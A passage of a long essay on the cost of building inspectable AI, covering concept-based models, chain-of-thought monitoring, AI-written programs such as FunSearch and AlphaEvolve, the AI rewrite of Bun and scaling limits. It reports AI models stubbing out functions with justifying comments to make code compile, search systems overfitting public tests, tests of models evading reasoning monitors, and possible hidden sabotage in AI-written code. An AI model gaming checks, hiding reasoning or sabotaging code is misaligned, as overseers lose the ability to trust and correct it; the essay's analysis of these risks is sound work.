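Madsen and colleagues measured how much the concepts reduce performance by training models with and without them, over a roughly thousandfold range of computation. They report a small difference that stays constant with scale. They also compared Steerling with open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation, and its average benchmark score was within about 10 per cent of theirs. This second comparison is hard to interpret because the models also differ in their training data and in how they generate text.

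The first comparison is better controlled, but it probably makes the trend look too favourable. The list of concepts was the same length at every model size, so it took up about 89 per cent of the smallest model's weights and only 4 per cent of Steerling's. The penalty was therefore likely to shrink as the models grew. The developers, who were testing their own product, acknowledge that this distorts their fitted curves.

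Steerling shows its user which concepts raised a word's score, but not why the model chose those concepts. An ordinary transformer chooses them, and it contains nearly all of the model's weights. John Wentworth's warning about labels also applies here. Another language model rated how well each concept's name matches the words the concept favours, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

| Restriction | What people can follow | Largest readable model so far | Measured penalty |
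|---|---|---|---|
| Few connections (Gao and colleagues) | Every step of a small circuit | Tens of millions of non-zero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
| Few active features (Mack and colleagues) | The features that enter each block of neurons, once someone has interpreted them | 1.3 billion weights | 8 to 14 times the training cost |
| Named concepts (Madsen and colleagues) | The last step before each word | 8 billion weights | A small, fixed loss of accuracy |

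In these three cases, the penalty is larger when people can follow more of the computation. The models differ in too many other ways to establish a general rule, but the smallest penalty can't be assumed to apply to the most thorough transparency.

### How far behind would a readable model be?

A cost factor is easier to judge as a delay. Suppose two developers have the same budget, and one of them pays *F* times as much for any given level of capability. That developer can match only the models that the leader trained when the leader's budget was *F* times smaller. If the leader's training computation grows by a factor *g* each year, the delay in months is

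delay = 12 × log *F* / log *g*

Take *g* as 4, a round number for illustration. Every doubling of the cost then adds six months.

| Cost factor | Delay |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months |
| 8 | 18 months |
| 14 | 23 months |
| 100 | 40 months |
| 1,000 | 60 months |

On these assumptions, a constant factor means a constant delay. The readable model improves as fast as its rival, and with a factor of 8 it stays 18 months behind. The delay is longer when computation grows more slowly. If computation only doubled each year, the same factor would mean a delay of three years, even though the difference in capability between the two models would be the same. If budgets stopped growing, the readable model's developer would need a better method or more money to reach the rival's level.

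A factor that grows with scale is much worse. Suppose a readable model needs 8 times as much computation as an ordinary model of equal capability, and this factor doubles with each step up in capability that would take an ordinary model four times as much computation. Part of each increase in computation then goes toward covering the larger factor. If the leader and the developer of the readable model both increase their computation 64-fold over three years, the readable model improves only as much as an ordinary model would with a 16-fold increase. By then the factor is 32 and the delay is 30 months, and the delay grows by four months every year.

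The little evidence we have suggests the opposite. The factor that Mack and colleagues measured fell from about 14 to about 8 as their network grew sixfold, which would shorten the delay from 23 months to 18. But that trend is based on only two networks, both tiny by current standards. Nobody knows what the factor would be for sparse-weight networks of a useful size, because they stop being readable before they get that large.

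The calculation also leaves out the cost of running a model. A developer who trains later can eventually catch up with today's models, but a sparse network would still cost 100 times as much per answer.

### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth. Her evidence comes mainly from structured data with meaningful features, such as tables of people's ages and criminal records.

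One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that courts in the United States use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors into account. A learning program called CORELS found three rules that were about as accurate on data from Broward County in Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

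error rate + *λ* × number of rules

where *λ* is the price of an extra rule. If *λ* is 0.01, a rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to earn its place. Finding the best list is a hard search problem, but CORELS solved this one in under a minute.

Rudin also argues that transparency can improve accuracy, because people can act on what they read. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, different algorithms performed within 1 per cent of each other. The team made much larger gains by reading the models' results, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them.

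CORELS is a readable learning method and is competitive within its field. But COMPAS is a weak baseline, because experts designed it without machine learning, and Rudin notes that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. Her broader claim that simple and complex methods perform about equally on such data is stronger evidence, but it depends on people having first chosen features such as age and previous offences. A language model starts with fragments of text, and nobody has a complete list of features for everything that text can describe. Guide Labs' 33,000 concepts are an attempt at such a list, but Steerling still needed unnamed concepts and a remainder.

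Rudin says that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but that designers can build some forms of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey she wrote with colleagues, repeats that there is no evidence of a general trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. It adds that accuracy almost always suffers when a model has to be sparse, especially if it is extremely small. OpenAI's sparse networks are therefore compatible with her view. She has good grounds for denying that transparency must always reduce accuracy, but her cases don't show how much it would reduce accuracy in a general language model.

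### Reasoning text that nobody designed to be transparent

Rudin is wary of explanations that are separate from the calculation they describe. If an explanation agrees with a model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user may not know which cases those are. Her worry also applies to the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes out before it answers. Reading these steps is the most widely used way to inspect current language models, but developers adopted the chain of thought because it improves the answers, and its readability was a by-product.

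A chain of thought is much easier to read than a sparse circuit, but it is weaker evidence of how the network reached its answer, because it is an output of the network and the circuit is part of the calculation. Madsen and colleagues point out that a chain of thought may give a plausible reason that had little to do with the answer. It is most informative when a problem is too long for the model to solve without writing things down, because the model then has to do some of its reasoning in the text.

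Developers use automatic monitors to check these texts for signs of misbehaviour. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that described such monitoring as valuable but "fragile". In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could rely on the model's reasoning text, compared with earlier models.

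OpenAI said this finding came largely from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. The company had seen no evidence that the model hid its reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. It still took the trend seriously and said it was continuing to investigate.

Some outside experts were more concerned about Astra's design. It uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before producing any text. According to Fortune (2026), these experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps, though they did not necessarily think that looping had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI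 researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning text monitorable. Without one, a company that kept its models' reasoning in words might have to give up a more efficient design that its competitors were free to use.

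## Programs written by AI systems

The readable networks built so far still learn by gradient descent, and they cost more than opaque ones. Under another plan, an opaque language model writes an ordinary program, people and automatic tools check it, and only the program goes into use. If this worked for a whole mind, people could have an AGI in plain code without writing the code themselves.

The plan addresses part of Sutton's explanation of why hand-designed systems lose. Human labour does not get cheaper when computers do, which is one reason Cyc grew so slowly. But a language model's labour is computation, so a developer with twice the budget can have twice as many lines written, or have the same lines tested and rewritten twice as often. Design then becomes a way of using computation, and the bitter lesson may no longer be an argument against it. It is still unclear how much capability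 a dollar buys when it goes to AI programmers instead of to training a network.

### A mind in plain code

In 2024 two researchers at a French AI safety organisation proposed a scheme of this kind. A language model would correct mistakes by proposing changes to a program's text, called pull requests, which reviewers could read, test and reject. Ordinary training corrects mistakes by slightly adjusting a network's weights. Early versions of the program could still contain small specialised networks for tasks like recognising shapes. The researchers admitted that the proposal was armchair reasoning. They preferred a collection of narrow programs, such as one to wash the dishes and another to walk the dog, to an autonomous AGI, which they thought would be too dangerous even if people could read it.

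They did not think the bitter lesson ruled out their plan. They took it to mean that computation and search are necessary, and they intended to use plenty of both, but they did not think it made deep learning necessary. Their best precedent was the chess engine Stockfish, which, before adopting a neural network, gained more than 700 Elo points while its code stayed about the same length. They also estimated the length of a plainly coded mind. Someone who learned a new concept every minute for 20 years would know about 10 million, and at ten lines of code each, that makes 100 million lines, the figure they give for Apple's macOS. But Cyc had about 30 million statements, three times the number of concepts in that estimate, and still fell far short of a mind, so the number of lines may not be the main obstacle.

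The researchers also built a small prototype to recognise one kind of flower. It combined a readable rule, that petals around a disk make a flower head, with tiny networks that detected the petals and the disk. On a test in which half the pictures showed the flower, the prototype was right 76 per cent of the time. A single small network trained in the usual way was right 92 per cent of the time, making a third as many errors. Sutton would have predicted this result, though a prototype this small is weak evidence.

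The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has similarly suggested that an enormous number of AI programmers, each more capable than any person, might succeed in writing AI by hand where human programmers failed.

If he is right, the first AGI would probably still be opaque. AI programmers able to write a mind from scratch would have to be roughly as capable as an AGI, and they would be trained networks, so the plan could at best produce an inspectable successor. The French researchers accepted this and wanted laboratories to confine the programming model, audit its code, and deploy only the audited programs. This requires every laboratory with a powerful model to refrain from deploying it directly, an arrangement the researchers themselves described as very unstable.

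### Counting palm trees

A former robotics developer answered Patel's suggestion with a challenge to write a function that counts the palm trees in a high-resolution photograph, given as a grid of numbers. A 4K picture holds nearly 25 million numbers, and the palms may be tiny, half hidden by a hotel, or printed on somebody's shirt. As with the robot that had to recognise an apple, the objection is that any function able to do this will be a giant array of numbers, whoever writes it. An army of superintelligent programmers might hand-code a chatbot at enormous cost, but it would fail when anyone presented it with situations they hadn't foreseen.

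The history of computer vision supports the developer's point about palm trees. An AI programmer asked for a palm counter today would most likely load a trained detector and write a few readable lines around it. It could also copy the detector's weights into the program as constants. The result would technically be source code, but nobody could follow it. People who want plain code therefore have to limit how much of a program's behaviour may depend on unexplained numbers, and that limit may make the program worse at its task.

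The claim about unforeseen situations is a less convincing argument for neural networks, because they also handle such situations badly. For example, KataGo, a Go program that uses a neural network, lost to amateurs who surrounded a ring of its stones.

Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a programmer would do much better to write down Newton's laws than to feed a neural network 10,000 observations of the planets. A few cases can be enough to confirm a short rule, so explicit code may work better where examples are scarce, for instance when a robot has to learn on the job. Someone else doubted that fuzziness alone makes a readable description impossible. Classical logic handles vague categories badly, but some other mathematics might let people reason about them, though nobody in the discussion could say what it would be.

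### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

AI systems have written short programs that solve problems nobody had solved by hand. In FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, a language model writes candidate programs and an automatic test rejects the bad ones. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied it to cap sets in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. A cap set is a collection of points, with every coordinate 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line. Three different points lie on a line if their values in each coordinate add up to a multiple of 3, as with (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2). In two dimensions the largest cap set has four points, for example (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points to choose from, and nobody knows how large a cap set can be.

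The search works like this:

1. People write a test that scores any candidate program, and a skeleton program with one function left to fill in. For cap sets, the skeleton adds points in order of priority and skips any point that would complete a line. The missing function sets the priorities.
2. The system picks two earlier versions of this function, favouring high scores and short text, and gives them to the language model with the better one last.
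3. The model writes a new version.
4. Other computers run the new program. They discard it if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer. Otherwise they store it with its score.
5. The system returns to step 2.

FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs so that one mediocre idea can't take over. Every four hours it deletes all the programs in the worse half of the populations and restarts each of those populations from a good program in the other half.

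FunSearch, which uses a language model to write programs, found a cap set in eight dimensions with 512 points, when the largest previously known had 496. Only 4 of 140 runs succeeded, and the experiments used about a million samples from the language model. The team had chosen a fast model over a better one, and found that the exact choice of model made little difference. In this case computation did produce the design, because the gain came from writing and testing an enormous number of programs.

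People could also learn from the programs. The program for the 512-point set gave each point a priority that depended partly on whether its coordinates matched when read from either end. The mathematicians used this to construct the set by hand. In a related problem about how fast cap sets can grow with the number of dimensions, they noticed that a program divided twelve coordinates into four groups of three, and that rotating the three coordinates within any group left the solution unchanged. They then restricted FunSearch to solutions with that kind of symmetry. This made the search much smaller, and the best known lower bound on the growth rate rose from 2.2180 to 2.2202. The program behind the final result was a few lines long and generated 237,984 vectors. Reading the code had helped people make the system more capable, which rarely happens with a trained network.

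FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, can change whole programs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known answer about 75 per cent of the time and improved on it 20 per cent of the time. It also wrote a rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. According to DeepMind's technical report, the rule gives each machine a score of

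−(*c* + *m* + *c*/*m* + *m*/*c*)

where *c* is the share of the machine's free processors that the job would take and *m* is the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 8 gigabytes free has *c* and *m* both at 0.5 and scores −3. One with 10 processors and 5 gigabytes free has *c* at 0.2 and *m* at 0.8 and scores −5.25. The first machine gets the job. On the second, it would have left eight processors idle with only one gigabyte of memory between them. Anyone who reads the formula can see that it penalises this kind of imbalance.

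The rule recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity. DeepMind's engineers had also tried deep reinforcement learning, which trains a network to make such decisions, but they chose the rule because it worked better and was easier to understand and debug.

In early 2026, Google DeepMind researchers working on a project called AutoHarness had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash write complete playing programs for 16 one-player text games. The programs used no language model while they played, and on average they scored higher than two stronger models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, that chose each move themselves. But the programs for the games and the data centres took short texts or a few exact numbers as input, and did not have to recognise anything in a picture.

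AI-written code also helps the developers of opaque systems. AlphaEvolve sped up one operation in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent, which shortened the whole training by 1 per cent. Making plainly coded systems easier to design therefore doesn't automatically close the gap between them and trained systems.

### What the search needs, and what it changes

Each of these programs had to satisfy an automatic test. In AlphaEvolve's mathematical work, the user typically supplies the test, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). Romera-Paredes and colleagues say their method works best when the test is quick and gives partial credit. It suits problems where a program can satisfy more and more of a list of conditions, but not theorem proving, because it is unclear how to score a proof that is nearly right.

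Writing a good test can be hard even for experts. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve, describes specialists who spent many months discovering constraints they had not known they needed to state. A developer who wanted an AGI written in plain code would need a test for general intelligence and good conduct. Training a language model by gradient descent is easier to start, because predicting the next word needs only text and gives a score at every word.

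This kind of search may also drift away from readable ideas. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve on 16 problems in mathematics and programming. A language model sorted every change into nine types, and its choices agreed well with those of people who sorted a sample of 200 changes. The most common type was tuning numerical constants. Structural changes were more likely to raise the score, but the systems spent less of their effort on them. About 30 per cent of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

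In the mathematical problems, the best programs ended up with a median of 1.7 times as many numerical constants as they had started with, but only 1.33 times as many lines. Constants chosen by trial and error are much like learned weights. A person can read a line that contains the constant 0.8317 without knowing why the value isn't 0.9. These programs were still short, and typically only four to six changes separated the best one from its starting point, so a patient reader could follow its history. A program that went through millions of such changes might be hard to understand even if each line were readable.

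The programs could also fit the test too closely. On one programming problem, a system raised its score on the public test but lost 1,610 rating points on a hidden test, while another system gained 1,606 on the same problem. People can at least look through a readable program for the part that exploits the test.

### The ARC puzzles

ARC, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, allows a more direct comparison between written programs and trained networks. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, for instance by filling each closed shape with yellow. The solver must apply the rule to a new grid and get every square right. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy. A solver can write a program that applies the rule or produce the answer grid directly.

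Johan Sokrates Wind won the first large contest in 2020 by solving about 21 per cent of the hidden puzzles. He wrote more than a hundred operations by hand, such as cropping or mirroring a grid, and his program searched for a chain of up to four operations that reproduced all the examples. Its solutions were easy to read. But with 140 operations, each extra step multiplies the computation needed for a full search by 140, so faster machines alone would not have let the program search much longer chains.

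Language models removed the need for a fixed list of operations. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, of the research organisation Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle. His system ran them on the examples, had the model revise the most promising ones, and kept those that fitted the examples. It solved about half of a public set of puzzles, and each doubling of the number of programs added around three percentage points. More computation produced better programs, as the argument about AI labour predicts, but large gains required far more of it. If the trend had continued, reaching 80 per cent would have taken ten more doublings, or about eight million programs per puzzle.

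Six months later, a preview of OpenAI's o3 outscored the systems that wrote programs. The model reasoned in text and then produced the answer grid directly. It scored 75.7 per cent on puzzles that the organisers had kept back, and 87.5 per cent with far more computation, at an estimated cost of thousands of dollars per puzzle. OpenAI had included ARC's public training puzzles in o3's training, which probably helped. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that by 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 98 per cent at 52 cents per puzzle.

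In December 2024 one competitor, Jeremy Berman, scored 53.6 per cent with a system that evolved Python programs much as FunSearch does. The following September he switched to evolving instructions in ordinary English, because many rules were awkward to express in Python. His score rose to 79.6 per cent, at $8.42 per puzzle, though some of the gain came from using a newer and better model, xAI's Grok 4. People can read English instructions even more easily than Python, but only another run of the model can carry them out, so a reader can no longer predict exactly what will happen.

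ARC therefore repeated Sutton's pattern in about five years. Programs written by a language model outperformed hand-written operations, and a trained model that wrote no program then outperformed those programs. The puzzles are a fair test for plain code because the grids are small and exact, and each puzzle has a rule that someone could state. Written programs kept one advantage, which is that anyone could run them on the examples before trusting them with the new grid, whereas a written line of reasoning may not describe how the model reached its answer.

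Results on the newest version of the test are more encouraging for designers. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player must discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, but the best score by a leading model at release was 0.5 per cent. In September the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the ordinary software around a model that shows it the game, carries out its moves and controls how much of the past it can still see. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Foundation's standard harness, which is used for every company's model. On the same day, it scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model can still see.

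The model was the same, so the difference of 37 percentage points came from design outside the network. Nobody had to write knowledge of the games into the harness. It helped through its designed structure, chiefly a better way of handling memory. This weakens any version of the bitter lesson in which design stops mattering once a network is large enough. OpenAI may also have trained Astra to work with these features, in which case the other harness lacked something Astra had learned to rely on. A person could read the harness and know what information Astra had when it moved, but not why it chose the move.

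### Half a million lines in eleven days

If AI systems did write a mind in plain code, somebody would have to inspect it. The rewriting of Bun in May 2026 suggests how much code that could involve. Bun runs JavaScript, the main language of websites, outside a browser. Its 535,496 lines were written in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory by hand, and mistakes had caused many crashes and leaks. Its founder, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects most such mistakes.

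Sumner (2026) estimated that three engineers who knew the code would need about a year to rewrite Bun in Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* recounts how he instead used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and finished in 11 days. At the busiest times, 64 copies of the model worked in parallel and wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The final change added just over a million lines and cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 16 cents a line. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he has an interest in the result. But Willison (2026), an independent developer, found the names of 563 of the Rust files inside the released version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which suggests that the company relies on the new code.

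Sumner did not read all the code. At 400 lines an hour, a brisk pace for careful review, a million lines would take one person about 15 months of full-time work. He spent three hours with the model working out a guide for translating Zig into Rust, checked the guide himself, and tried it on three files before starting on the other 1,445. Two other copies of the model reviewed each change without seeing the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and their instructions were to assume the change was wrong. Sumner read many of the reviews and compared much of the new code with the Zig original. When he found a recurring mistake, he changed the instructions and had the models redo the work.

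When the models were told to make the code compile, they at first replaced difficult functions with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

He trusted the result mainly because Bun already had tests that made more than a million checks and did not depend on the language Bun was written in. All the tests passed before he merged the code. Users and developers later found 19 bugs that the rewrite had introduced, and the team fixed them. The rewrite also fixed 128 bugs in the old version.

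Several of the 19 came from lines that looked the same in both languages but did different things. In one, the program performed an action and checked its result in a single line. Zig always runs such a line, but Rust leaves it out of the version that goes to users, so the action never happened. The line looked correct to anyone who compared the two texts. As with the label "statue" in Cyc, readers could easily supply a meaning that the machine did not use.

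Bun's team can nevertheless understand the new code easily, because it closely follows the Zig version, which people had designed. An AGI written by AI would have no such original to compare it with, and no existing set of a million checks for what it should do.

### When reviewers fall behind

Ordinary companies have started to face the same problem. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double each engineer's output within a year. The company reached this target in the tenth month, and by then its own labels marked about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI.

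| | Before the announcement | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that a person reviewed with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved the additional ones without comment.

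Quality did not drop suddenly. The company didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss slow damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. Their evidence also comes from one company that gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools. For anyone who hopes to inspect an AGI, the flat error rate is less reassuring than it looks. People at this company could have read every line of code, but increasingly did not. A company that notices no immediate harm when it stops reading its code has little reason to start again.

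The company's reviewers were also looking for honest mistakes, whereas a model with aims of its own might hide something on purpose. The Underhanded C Contest used to invite programmers to write malicious code that looked innocent, and the best entries looked like clear code with at most a small mistake. Someone replying to the 2024 proposal cited the contest and concluded that catching all deliberate sabotage requires catching all bugs. Using other copies of the same model as reviewers helps catch careless mistakes, as it did for Bun, but the copies may share the author's blind spots or, in the worst case, its aims.

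Code has an advantage over weights because simple tools can check some properties of a program without anyone reading it. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory requires programmers to write loops whose maximum number of iterations a tool can confirm, and forbids several techniques that make a program's behaviour hard to predict. Rust's compiler listed about 16,000 errors in the first draft of the new Bun, and it guarantees that most of the finished code never uses memory after releasing it, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Only about 4 per cent of the lines are in sections where the programmer has switched off some of these checks, so a reviewer looking for memory errors knows where to look.

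An AI programmer could be held to much stricter rules than people, who would find them too tedious to tolerate. But a checking tool can verify only what someone has stated exactly. It can confirm that a household robot's program will finish each calculation in time. A person would have to judge whether the program's rule for stepping around objects also covers a child asleep on the floor. That person would need to find the rule among millions of lines of code and have time to think about it.

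## Large language models and the supply of computation

Large language models now write whole programs, and many of their developers regard them as the bitter lesson's greatest success. Sutton thinks they may instead be among the methods that lose out in the way the lesson predicts, and he has said that the lesson describes a period of history that may end. His doubts matter because the argument against inspectable AI assumes that the methods that have outperformed hand design so far will keep doing so until someone builds AGI.

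### What more computation buys

A scaling law for language models predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text it trained on. The best-known one comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 models and in 2022 fitted this formula to the results:

*L* = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28

Here *L* is the model's average error in predicting the next token, *N* is the number of weights, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The error never falls below 1.69, because even a perfect model can't always predict the next token. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations.

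The team's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For this model, the second term is 0.083 and the third is 0.163, so the error is about 1.94. A model with ten times as many weights and ten times as much text needs a hundred times the computation, and its error under the formula is 1.81. The avoidable part of the error falls by about half, from 0.25 to 0.12. Other researchers have since revised the constants, but returns still diminish steadily with the new values.

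The formula also implies that a language model can make good use of growing computation only if the supply of text grows too. If *D* stays at 1.4 trillion, the third term stays at 0.163, and no number of extra weights can bring the error below 1.85. A developer with enough text could reach that level with 16 times Chinchilla's computation, by making both the model and its training text four times as large.

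### Sutton's doubts

In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, Patel told Sutton that people cite his essay to justify ever larger language models. Sutton agreed that the models use massive computation, up to the limits of the internet, but said they also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another case of built-in knowledge that helped at first but was later surpassed.

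Sutton also objected that a language model has no goal, because it learns to predict what a person would say next and gets no feedback on whether saying it was right. A chess program, by contrast, learns from whether it won. Patel replied that developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, and that some had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton thought mathematics was a special case because a computer can work out what follows from mathematical assumptions, but has to learn the consequences of acting in the physical world.

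Sutton kept to this view in 2026. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he left open whether another approach would supersede language models. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called them both a positive and a negative example of his lesson. He also rejected the usual answer to the shortage of text, which is to have computers generate more. His former student Javed asked who would produce this synthetic data if the engineers at the big laboratories all went on holiday. Someone has to judge which data are good, so human expertise remains the bottleneck. When the interviewer pointed out that some self-driving cars learn mostly in simulation, Javed said engineers had to correct the simulator each time it failed to match the road.

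Both men now have a commercial interest in being right. In July, Constantin (2026) reported on Sutton's new company, Oak Lab, in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. According to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton's new venture*, the company wants to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Sutton told his audience at MIT that he could not yet show a large example of the design, because neural networks that keep learning tend to forget old skills or lose the ability to acquire new ones.

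### A store of fuel

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel borrows a comparison of training text to fossil fuel from Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's designers. Nobody could have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels, and using up a finite fuel on the way was not a dead end. Similarly, AlphaGo started from human games and was already superhuman before AlphaGo Zero did better without them. Patel argues that no one could have trained a model to win Olympiad medals by trial and error alone, since a model that knows nothing would almost never produce a correct proof to learn from. He concedes that today's models learn nothing lasting while people use them, need far too many examples, and depend on data that will run out.

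Trask argues in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* that even if babies don't learn by imitation, they inherit the results of evolution. A machine that discarded everything people have learned and evolution has produced would have to repeat much of the computation behind it. On this view, using human text saves computation for as long as the supply of text lasts.

*The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, an essay on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, is closer to Sutton's view. It argues that language models work because of the scale of both human data and computation. In slides from March 2026, its author, Anna Rogers, says the comparison with board games fails for language because a Go program can generate new games on its own, but a computer can't make up the facts that belong in a summary. Rogers (2026) therefore thinks that a system which models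 human knowledge will always depend on people to supply it. She asks for efficient ways to trace a model's output back to the data behind it. These would restore the record Cyc had of where each piece of knowledge came from.

People who want an inspectable system gain little whichever side is right about language models. Training on human text gives a model knowledge without making it readable, and a machine that learns from experience would also store what it learns in weights. Sutton does expect people to understand the AI they build. He told Patel that humanity is moving from making intelligent beings it doesn't understand (children) to designing minds whose workings it does understand. At MIT he suggested that the core of such a mind might fit into about five pages of code. But those pages would describe the learning procedure, and he has always held that what a mind learns is too complex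 for anyone to write down.

Sutton's proposed design, OaK, is slightly more open to inspection than this suggests. The agent picks out features of its world, sets itself the problem of bringing each one about, learns how to do so, and learns to predict the results. Anyone could compare these predictions with what happens. But nobody would have named the features, and the agent would keep changing after an inspection. The fixed weights he complains about have the advantage that a model stays the same after it is inspected.

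### Cheaper computation and more computation

When Patel asked whether the bitter lesson would still hold after the arrival of AGI, Sutton called it "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said it need not apply to the next 70 years. This is a large concession, because the second premise of the argument against inspectable AI is that the pattern will last.

His essay attributed the pattern to the falling price of computation, but in recent years training runs have grown mainly because developers spend more on them. Researchers at the institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the largest training runs were using four to five times as much computation each year. Their estimates of chip prices imply that a dollar buys only about 30 to 40 per cent more computation each year. At 35 per cent, a fixed budget would take ten years to buy 20 times as much computation, while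 training runs growing 4.5-fold a year become 20 times as large in two. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of training leading models has risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Longer training and less precise arithmetic also contributed to the growth in computation.

The price of computation can keep falling for decades, but spending on it can't outgrow the economy. Tom's Hardware reports in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies' planned investment was up 77 per cent on 2025. Four more years at that rate would take it past $7 trillion, more than a fifth of current American output. Investors will want to see profits long before then. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37 per cent.

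Chips have not been the tightest limit so far. Fortune reported in August 2026 that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had more than doubled its quarterly revenue in a year, to $96 billion, though revenue does not measure how much computation buyers got. Electric power may be harder to expand. Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (2026) puts the biggest operating site at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In 2024 Epoch found that the power needed for leading training runs was doubling every year. If the largest site had to keep pace, it would need about 30 gigawatts by 2031, close to the average electricity use of the United Kingdom. Developers can spread a training run over several sites so that no single site needs such a large supply, but this does not reduce the total power needed.

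Text may run out sooner. Under Hoffmann's rule, a developer with 4.5 times the computation should use a little over twice as much text. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch estimated the usable stock of public human text at around 300 trillion. A developer who started at 15 trillion tokens and slightly more than doubled that amount each year would reach 300 trillion in about four years, by 2028. Developers can delay this by reusing text a few times, adding images and private records, or spending more on reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts.

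Despite these limits, progress showed little sign of slowing by the autumn of 2026. The best score on Epoch's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and GPT-6 Astra scored 17 points higher than GPT-5 had about 13 months earlier. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher Toby Ord expected progress to slow appreciably from 2027. The economist Brad DeLong, in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, thinks language models have made Sutton's lesson truer than Sutton would have dared imagine, at least for problems that resemble search or learning, and he asks where the limits of that class of problems are.

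### How fast do the methods improve?

Better methods can make up for scarce computation. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues, also at Epoch, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months.

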